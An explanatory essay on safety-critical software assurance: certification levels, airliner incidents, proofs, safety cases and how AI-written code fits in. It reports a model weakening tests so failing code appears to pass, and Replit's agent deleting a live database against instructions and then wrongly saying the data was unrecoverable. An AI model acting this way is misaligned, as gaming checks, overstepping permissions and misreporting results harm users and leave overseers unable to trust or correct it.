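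The obvious remedy is for a person who knows the system to write the most important tests from the requirements, before seeing the code. The team must also stop the model from editing those tests, because the model can make a failing test pass by weakening the test instead of correcting the code, and the test report looks the same either way.

### What machine-checked proof adds

A proof checker is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules. It can be small enough for experts to examine thoroughly, and it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. If a language model produces nine wrong proofs and one right one, the checker rejects the nine. The team still has to trust the checker, the formal statement of what the code should do, and the assumptions about the compiler and computer, but it doesn't have to trust the model.

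Someone still has to read the formal statement carefully. Suppose a model is asked to write a program that sorts a list of alarms by urgency, and the statement requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The statement must also require that the output contain exactly the same alarms as the input.

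Proof used to take too much work for most projects. The best-known example, the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel, took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of C. Language models could greatly reduce this work, because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. In *Toward Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues describe work at Collins Aerospace to connect OpenAI's Codex coding agents to proof tools funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, with the aim of turning requirements in ordinary language into verified code. The least certain step is the first, where someone still has to confirm that the formal requirements match what people meant.

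### Vibe coding and the Replit incident

In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by telling a model what to do without reading the code it writes. He recommended that programmers "forget that the code even exists", and thought this was fine for throwaway weekend projects. For a program that nobody depends on, the method is close to what NASA allows in Class E.

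In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was trying out vibe coding on Replit, a service whose AI agent builds and runs applications. On the ninth day, the agent deleted a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. The agent's messages then stated that he could not recover the data, but he did. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) cites the deletion as a reason for stronger safeguards on coding agents.

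Reading the application's code would probably not have prevented this, because the agent did the damage with a command it ran while working. The main weakness was that the agent could reach live data. Lemkin's instruction was text that the model might not follow, whereas a partition would have blocked the command. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent's mistake can damage only a copy.

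### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the language of most web applications. In 2026, its creator Jarred Sumner moved it from Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines, according to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

One person could not have read the result in that time. At 300 lines an hour, reading 535,000 lines takes almost 1,800 hours, or 45 working weeks. Much of the evidence that the new version worked came from Bun's existing test suite. Those tests are better evidence than tests Claude might have written during the port, because they had already passed on the old version and could not have been affected by Claude misunderstanding a feature.

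Rust's compiler provides a second check by rejecting many mistakes in handling memory, such as using memory after releasing it, except in sections the programmer marks as unsafe. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) recommends such memory-safe languages, and more generally favors evidence that a computer can verify over documents that people have to vet.

This approach suits a port unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do in almost any situation, a reference that a team building something new doesn't have. Even for Bun, the tests could not reveal differences in behaviour that they did not cover, and a port can faithfully copy the original's faults. This risk is acceptable for a web developer, who can go back to the previous version if an update fails, but there are fewer ways to recover on a spacecraft heading to the Moon.

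### When AI-written code can go unread

The best argument for leaving code unread is that people can't keep up with it. NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2026) warns that developers already produce software much faster than anyone can understand and verify it. Human readers also miss faults, as even the Shuttle's reviewers did. Programmers already leave most compiled code unread because they trust the compiler. If automated checks are good enough, engineers might do more good by working on requirements and tests than by reading code.

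The comparison with compilers is weak, because a compiler translates a precise language, while a language model has to infer the meaning of ambiguous sentences. People who read the code can also notice problems that no test covers, such as a missing condition, and somebody has to understand the program when it fails. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, uses the term "cognitive debt" for what developers lose when they stop following their own software. LeadDev also describes a class in which the computer scientist Christian Kästner asked students to fix a security flaw in an AI agent. Their coding assistant proposed a convincing two-step confirmation that did not work at all, and about 80% of the students lost points.

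The existing levels are a reasonable guide to how much checking AI-written code needs. At Level D, DO-178C doesn't require anyone to review the source code. An AI-written program at that level can also go unread, as long as the team tests it against requirements that a person has checked. Even the tests are optional for a Class E script that can't reach live data or equipment.

From Level C upwards, aviation requires the team to check the code against detailed requirements. A proof or a qualified tool can do parts of this check, but a language model's assurance that the code is correct can't replace any of it. For ASIL A, the car standard highly recommends a walk-through led by the code's author. If a model wrote the code, an engineer has to learn it well enough to lead the walk-through, which could take longer than writing the code.

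NASA's classes leave a gap for some safety-critical software in the middle of the scale. The laser program that checks the laboratory door is safety-critical but only Class D, so the directive's matrix requires neither a peer review nor compliance with the rule on generated code. Under the older edition of the handbook, that rule applied to the safety-critical parts of Class D software. A language model could now write both the door check and its tests without anyone having to read either, unless the separate safety standard or the laboratory's own rules prevent it.

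## Evidence on whether stricter levels make software safer

Whether it matters that nobody reads the laser program's door check depends on how much safety the work at higher levels adds. Defenders of the levels often claim together that assured software is safe in service, that software at higher levels has fewer dangerous faults, and that the standards are the reason. There is a good deal of evidence for the first claim, very little for the second, and almost none about the cause.

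### The record of airliner software

Airliners have the best-documented record. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, wrote that investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, wrote that they had not attributed any accident that destroyed an aircraft to one either, when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service. If each jet flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would log a billion hours in about 15 years. By the rule of three, a billion hours without such a crash would limit the rate to about three per billion hours for all the software on board. Testing could not produce evidence on that scale, but the figure is an average over many different programs, so a less safe one could go unnoticed.

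Software has also prevented crashes. Rushby credits enhanced ground proximity warning systems with largely eliminating accidents in which disoriented pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. These accidents used to cause about half of all aviation deaths.

Rushby and Daniels wrote before the two 737 MAX crashes, in which MCAS worked as specified. Those crashes end the record of no crashes caused by software error only if "software error" includes dangerous behavior by software that meets its requirements, and passengers have good reason to prefer that broader definition.

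### Two upsets over Australia

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 bound from Perth to Kuala Lumpur pitched up by itself at about 11,600 metres. It climbed another 900 metres while its indicated airspeed fell from 500 to 293 kilometres an hour, and the stall warning went off. The captain disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the upset to the unit that measures the aircraft's motion. The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) describes this sequence:

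1. In June 2001, one of the unit's six accelerometers failed and began to give high readings. The software stopped using it.
2. The unit restarted whenever the aircraft's power was switched off and on. The software did not check the stored record of the failure when it started up.
3. A different accelerometer failed during the 2005 flight. The software then brought the one that had failed four years earlier back into its calculations.

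Every version of the software contained the error. Other functions hid its effect in one version, until a revision in 1998 exposed it again. The developers had followed DO-178A, along with changes that were about to appear in DO-178B, but none of their tests reproduced this sequence. Boeing's flight control computer had a function that limited the effect of bad readings. Boeing kept this function even though analysis had suggested that such readings could not occur, and it helped to prevent a more severe upset.

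Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, had a worse upset on 7 October 2008. Its flight control computers compared three readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and normally averaged two of them. If one of those two suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single spike in the data, but not a second one 1.2 seconds later. A faulty unit sent spikes with that spacing, and the computers pushed the nose down. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

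The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) classes the effect of the upset as hazardous rather than catastrophic. The upset was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, which the ATSB considered within the allowed probability. One event in 28 million hours is a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, below the limit of 10⁻⁷. But with only one event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the true rate could have been above the limit.

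The fault on the Qantas flight was in the algorithm's design, and peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had all failed to reveal it. The 777 fault is harder to classify because the ATSB called it an error in the algorithm but also found that the test requirements had left out the conditions that triggered it.

Rushby attributes essentially all failures of flight software to flawed requirements and none to programming errors. If he is right, the checks that compare code with its requirements work well, and the weak point is the earlier step, when engineers turn what the aircraft needs into requirements for the software. A stricter level helps less there because most of the work it adds concerns the design, code and tests. However, outsiders see only part of the evidence, because companies don't publish their internal data and a fault usually becomes public only after an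 incident.

Pilots also deserve some credit for the record. Daniels worries that aviation has relied less on its automation than people think, and points out that the 777's captain could switch off the autopilot and land. The same software might have a worse record in an aircraft without a pilot.

### Comparing Level A with Level B

Daniels knew of no public data on how many defects remain in Level A software, or on how that number differs between levels. The closest to a direct comparison comes from Andy German of the British company QinetiQ, whose group advised the UK Ministry of Defence on certifying large military aircraft. In 2003, he described the results of static analysis in an article for CrossTalk, a US journal of defence software engineering.

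The analysts examined code for flight control, engine control, fuel management, anti-icing, brakes and other systems. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines. The analysts looked for anomalies such as variables that a program reads before giving them a value, code that can never run, and differences between the code and its specification. They found no significant difference in anomaly rates between software developed to Level A and Level B of DO-178B. They did find large differences between programming languages:

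| Language | Average anomalies per thousand lines |
|---|---|
| C | 26 to 167 |
| Pascal | 50 |
| Ada | 25 |
| PLM | 20 |
| Lucol | 12.5 |
| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada | 4 |

German concluded that even the most extensive testing leaves anomalies that static analysis can find. His result is a good reason to do both, but it is much weaker evidence that Level A is no safer than Level B, because he gave no separate rates for the two levels and did not say how many programs were in each group. The levels were also very similar. By Rushby's count, DO-178B had 66 objectives for Level A and 65 for Level B, although Level A required more independent checking. A comparison with Level D, which had 28 objectives, would have been more informative.

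The most serious problem is that only about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. At the average rate, a Level B program with 100,000 lines of Ada would contain 2,500 anomalies, about 25 of them relevant to safety. If Level A work removed half of those 25 and nothing else, the total would fall by only half a percent, too little for an analyst comparing totals to notice.

The comparison between languages has a similar weakness, because different teams wrote different systems in each language. A team that chooses SPARK may also be more careful in other ways.

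German also found surprising amounts of dead code at both levels, so some teams had apparently not dealt with everything their coverage measurements should have revealed.

Other figures show that careful teams can leave few faults, but they don't come from comparisons between levels. Ladkin (2005) reports that he and three other specialists agreed that good current practice results in fewer than one defect per thousand delivered lines. The Shuttle's contractor reported fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand changed lines, but nobody built a second version of the Shuttle's software to a lower standard for comparison.

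### Whether the standards deserve the credit

Even a clear difference between levels would not show that the standards caused it. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, argue that researchers have hardly tested whether these standards work. Careful developers might comply with the standards and produce safe software without the compliance making the software safer. Some participants in a workshop organised by Graydon and Holloway thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards.

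Rushby lists several other possible reasons for aviation's good record:

- Few companies develop aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture.
- Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers.
- Aircraft designs change slowly, so a standard based on past experience still fits new ones.
- Investigators study accidents and incidents thoroughly, and regulators use the lessons.
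- The FAA authorises engineers inside the companies to check compliance, and these engineers know the systems well.

Rushby worried that companies had begun to outsource software to places without this tradition. This could serve as a natural experiment. If the new suppliers followed DO-178 equally well but their software had more dangerous faults, the older companies' experience probably mattered more than the standard.

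The workshop took place in May 2014, and Graydon and Holloway (2015) also published a full report on it. One difficulty was agreeing on what it means for a standard to work. A standard might reduce doubt about the software, prevent particular mistakes, make developers more competent, or give regulators a reason to refuse a bad system. It could do the last of these well even if its technical requirements were mediocre.

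Graydon and Holloway considered three main kinds of study:

- **Historical records.** Researchers could compare faults or incidents in software built to different standards or levels. Companies are reluctant to release the data, and they don't all count faults in the same way.
- **Surveys.** Researchers could ask assessors how they interpret a requirement. This would reveal disagreements, but an assessor's opinion of MC/DC does not show whether MC/DC works.
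- **Experiments with people.** Researchers could plant faults in code and count how many the inspectors find. It is hard to recruit professionals for long enough, and students may not be representative.

They suggested that a trusted intermediary could collect company data and remove the names. Employers could also let their engineers take part in experiments, much as they let them review technical papers.

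Daniels proposed an experiment on existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. One team would verify it to Level D. Another would verify it to Level C, then do the extra work for Level B and finally Level A. The researchers would compare the number of defects found with the effort spent at each step. This would be feasible, but it would measure only how well each level finds faults in finished code, not whether stricter rules also prevent faults while a team is writing requirements and code.

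The lack of evidence matters when companies want to save money. Daniels warns that if nobody knows why DO-178B works, someone could remove a requirement that matters. For example, Rushby thinks MC/DC has at least two benefits besides thorough testing. Testers have to write their tests from the requirements, so they can cover every branch only if the requirements are detailed enough. Gaps in coverage also reveal dead code. A company that replaced MC/DC with another way to test thoroughly could lose both benefits without noticing.

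### The missing link between techniques and failure rates

Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, argues that there is no technical basis for linking the failure rates for each SIL to the software techniques that IEC 61508 recommends for it. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, similarly describes the choice of techniques as a value judgement. Using the recommended techniques does not necessarily achieve the target failure rate, and nobody could prove it if it did.

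In 2001, John McDermid and David Pumfrey asked why there was no consensus on software safety. In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014), McDermid partly blames the way people write standards. He suggests that standards differ because they come out of a social process and don't describe what any company does. If committees had good measurements of each technique's effect, they would probably agree more, for instance about formal proof.

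Bishop tried to supply the missing link with a formula that he had developed with Robin Bloomfield. Suppose a fault causes failures at an average rate of φ per hour, and testers remove it the first time it does so. The probability that it survives T hours of testing is e^(−φT), so on average it adds φe^(−φT) to the later failure rate. Testers soon find a fault with a high φ, while one with a low φ does little harm. The worst case is φ = 1/T, which adds 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. For N faults, the failure rate after testing is therefore at most:

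N/(eT)

To guarantee the SIL 1 limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours after 10,000 hours of realistic testing, programs may contain no more than 0.27 dangerous faults on average, so most must have none. Each higher SIL lowers that average tenfold. Because the formula depends on the total number of faults, using the same table of techniques for programs of every size is a problem. A team that leaves three faults per thousand lines will leave three in a thousand-line program and 3,000 in a million-line program.

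Bishop applied the formula to a real project that had followed a SIL 1 process. The team found 800 faults in the 200,000-line program, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the formula gave a lower bound of 1,440 to 2,880 hours on the average time between dangerous failures. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the bound was probably pessimistic, but Bishop thinks the true figure is unlikely to be more than ten times better, which would still fall well short of SIL 1. The system met its actual safety requirements only because other safeguards prevented most of the possible harm.

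Defenders of the levels can accept all this and still want to keep them. Redmill values a SIL because it sets a target and makes the team work more rigorously when the target is harder. Experts' time is scarce, and allocating it by a rough ranking of programs is better than spreading it evenly. Levels also expose neglect. An assessor can't measure a failure rate of one in 100 million hours but can see that nobody reviewed the code. Under the US military standard, a manager has to deal with the recorded risk from any skipped work. These are good reasons to use levels to organise work, but they don't justify quoting a SIL's failure rate as if someone had measured it.

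McDermid suggests testing a more modest claim, that a higher level removes more doubt about the software than a lower one. Experts could first compare the requirements on paper, and researchers could then run experiments with students and study company data. He suspects that EN 50128, the former railway standard, would fail this test because of how it states its requirements. Its successor, EN 50716, might also have trouble passing, because it recommends the same techniques for SIL 3 as for SIL 4.

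### Probability of perfection

It is similarly puzzling that a higher DAL in aviation requires more evidence that the software is correct, when the safety target is a lower rate of failure. Rushby explains an answer developed by Littlewood, Strigini and others, who call software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfect software must do what its requirements should have said, so MCAS, which correctly implemented its written requirements, was not perfect. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but an engineer might consider perfection more likely for Level A software than for Level B.

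A perfect program never fails, so only imperfect ones contribute to the probability of failure:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Development work can reduce the first factor and testing can reduce the second. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1. They typically ask for enough tests to show that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands, which takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If they accepted that good development gives a 90% chance of perfection, about 300 such tests would support the same result.

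Aviation does the reverse and does not count testing as a measure of reliability, which amounts to assuming that imperfect software will fail. To meet the target for catastrophic failures, the chance that Level A software is imperfect would have to be about one in a billion. Rushby doubts that DO-178B achieves this. From the known incidents, he estimates that recent flight software may fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often. He also thinks that extensive testing of the whole aircraft may reduce the chance that imperfect software fails to one in 1,000. If so, the chance of imperfection would be about one in 10,000.

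These are rough guesses, and even one in 10,000 is hard to justify from experience. The formula that gave a one-in-twelve chance of falling short after ten successful projects would require about 10,000 successes, all with software known to be perfect. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposed experiments to test the theory itself, because safety-critical software reveals too few faults and failures to compare standards directly.

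The idea is more useful for monitors. Knight and Leveson showed that engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two programs, because both may fail on the same difficult input. But a perfect monitor works even on inputs that make the main program fail. Suppose the main program fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect. Even if an imperfect monitor failed every time the main program did, both would fail together at most once in a million demands on average. The calculation assumes that doubts about the two programs are independent, so a mistaken requirement shared by both would invalidate it. The monitor also has to be simple enough to make a 99% chance of perfection believable, and engineers have to consider false alarms separately.

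### Safety cases

The main alternative to relying on a level is to make a safety case for the particular system, in which developers have to explain why their evidence supports the claim that it is safe. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly observe in *Software Safety Arguments* that developers usually justify their software mainly by appealing to the standard they followed.

A team might claim that the cabin valve program never opens the valve fully at high altitude, and support the claim with tests of every requirement that achieve full MC/DC. McDermid recommends including possible objections in the argument. One is that the program might crash from an error the tests did not trigger, such as a division by zero. The team could answer with static analysis, but it would then also have to show that the analysis tool is trustworthy. Answering objections this way exposes remaining assumptions that a list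 of completed objectives can hide.

Rushby thinks a safety case could give stronger assurance at a lower cost, because the team can concentrate on the dangers of its own system. A standard, however, sets a minimum and draws on many people's experience. He regards a standard as a general safety case with an unwritten argument.

A team arguing that its system is safe may look mainly for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Leveson has made this confirmation bias a central objection to safety cases. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. A 2009 review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave judged the safety case "worthless", in Rushby's summary. It found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because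 it had flown for decades, treated the work largely as paperwork, and missed the danger that caused the fire.

The Nimrod's problem was fuel near hot pipes, not software, but a software team could make the same mistake. One remedy is to have a separate group argue that the system is unsafe. A standard also gives some protection, because a team can't drop a required test for fear of an inconvenient result. Carmakers already combine the approaches, since ISO 26262 requires both a safety case and specific evidence.

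A safety case may also demand more of the regulator, who has to judge an unfamiliar argument instead of checking a list. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (Holloway and Johnson, 2014) outlined studies to find out whether regulators need more competence when standards leave the methods open.

### What a higher level costs

Public evidence on cost is also thin. The best comparison by level is still Quéré and Baufreton's aviation ranking, which places A and B about equal and well above C but gives no figures in money or hours. Their group included engineers from Airbus, Dassault Aviation and Safran, who should know how the work compares, but the ranking is not a measurement of cost.

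German gives the cost of one extra check, static analysis by an independent team after the software was finished. For an average military aircraft with about 500,000 lines of safety-critical code, it cost less than $13 million, which is less than $26 a line and less than 0.4% of the cost of developing the aircraft. He expected it to be cheaper during development. Formal proof was much slower, at about five lines per person per day, so proving all 500,000 lines would have taken about 450 person-years.

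If the ranking is right, it is less surprising that German found no difference between levels A and B, because a team that puts about the same effort into both levels might well leave about the same number of anomalies. The expensive step is from C to B, so a manufacturer would learn much more about what the extra spending achieves by comparing those two levels. Daniels's experiment could provide that comparison, because the same team would record its effort and the faults it found at each step.
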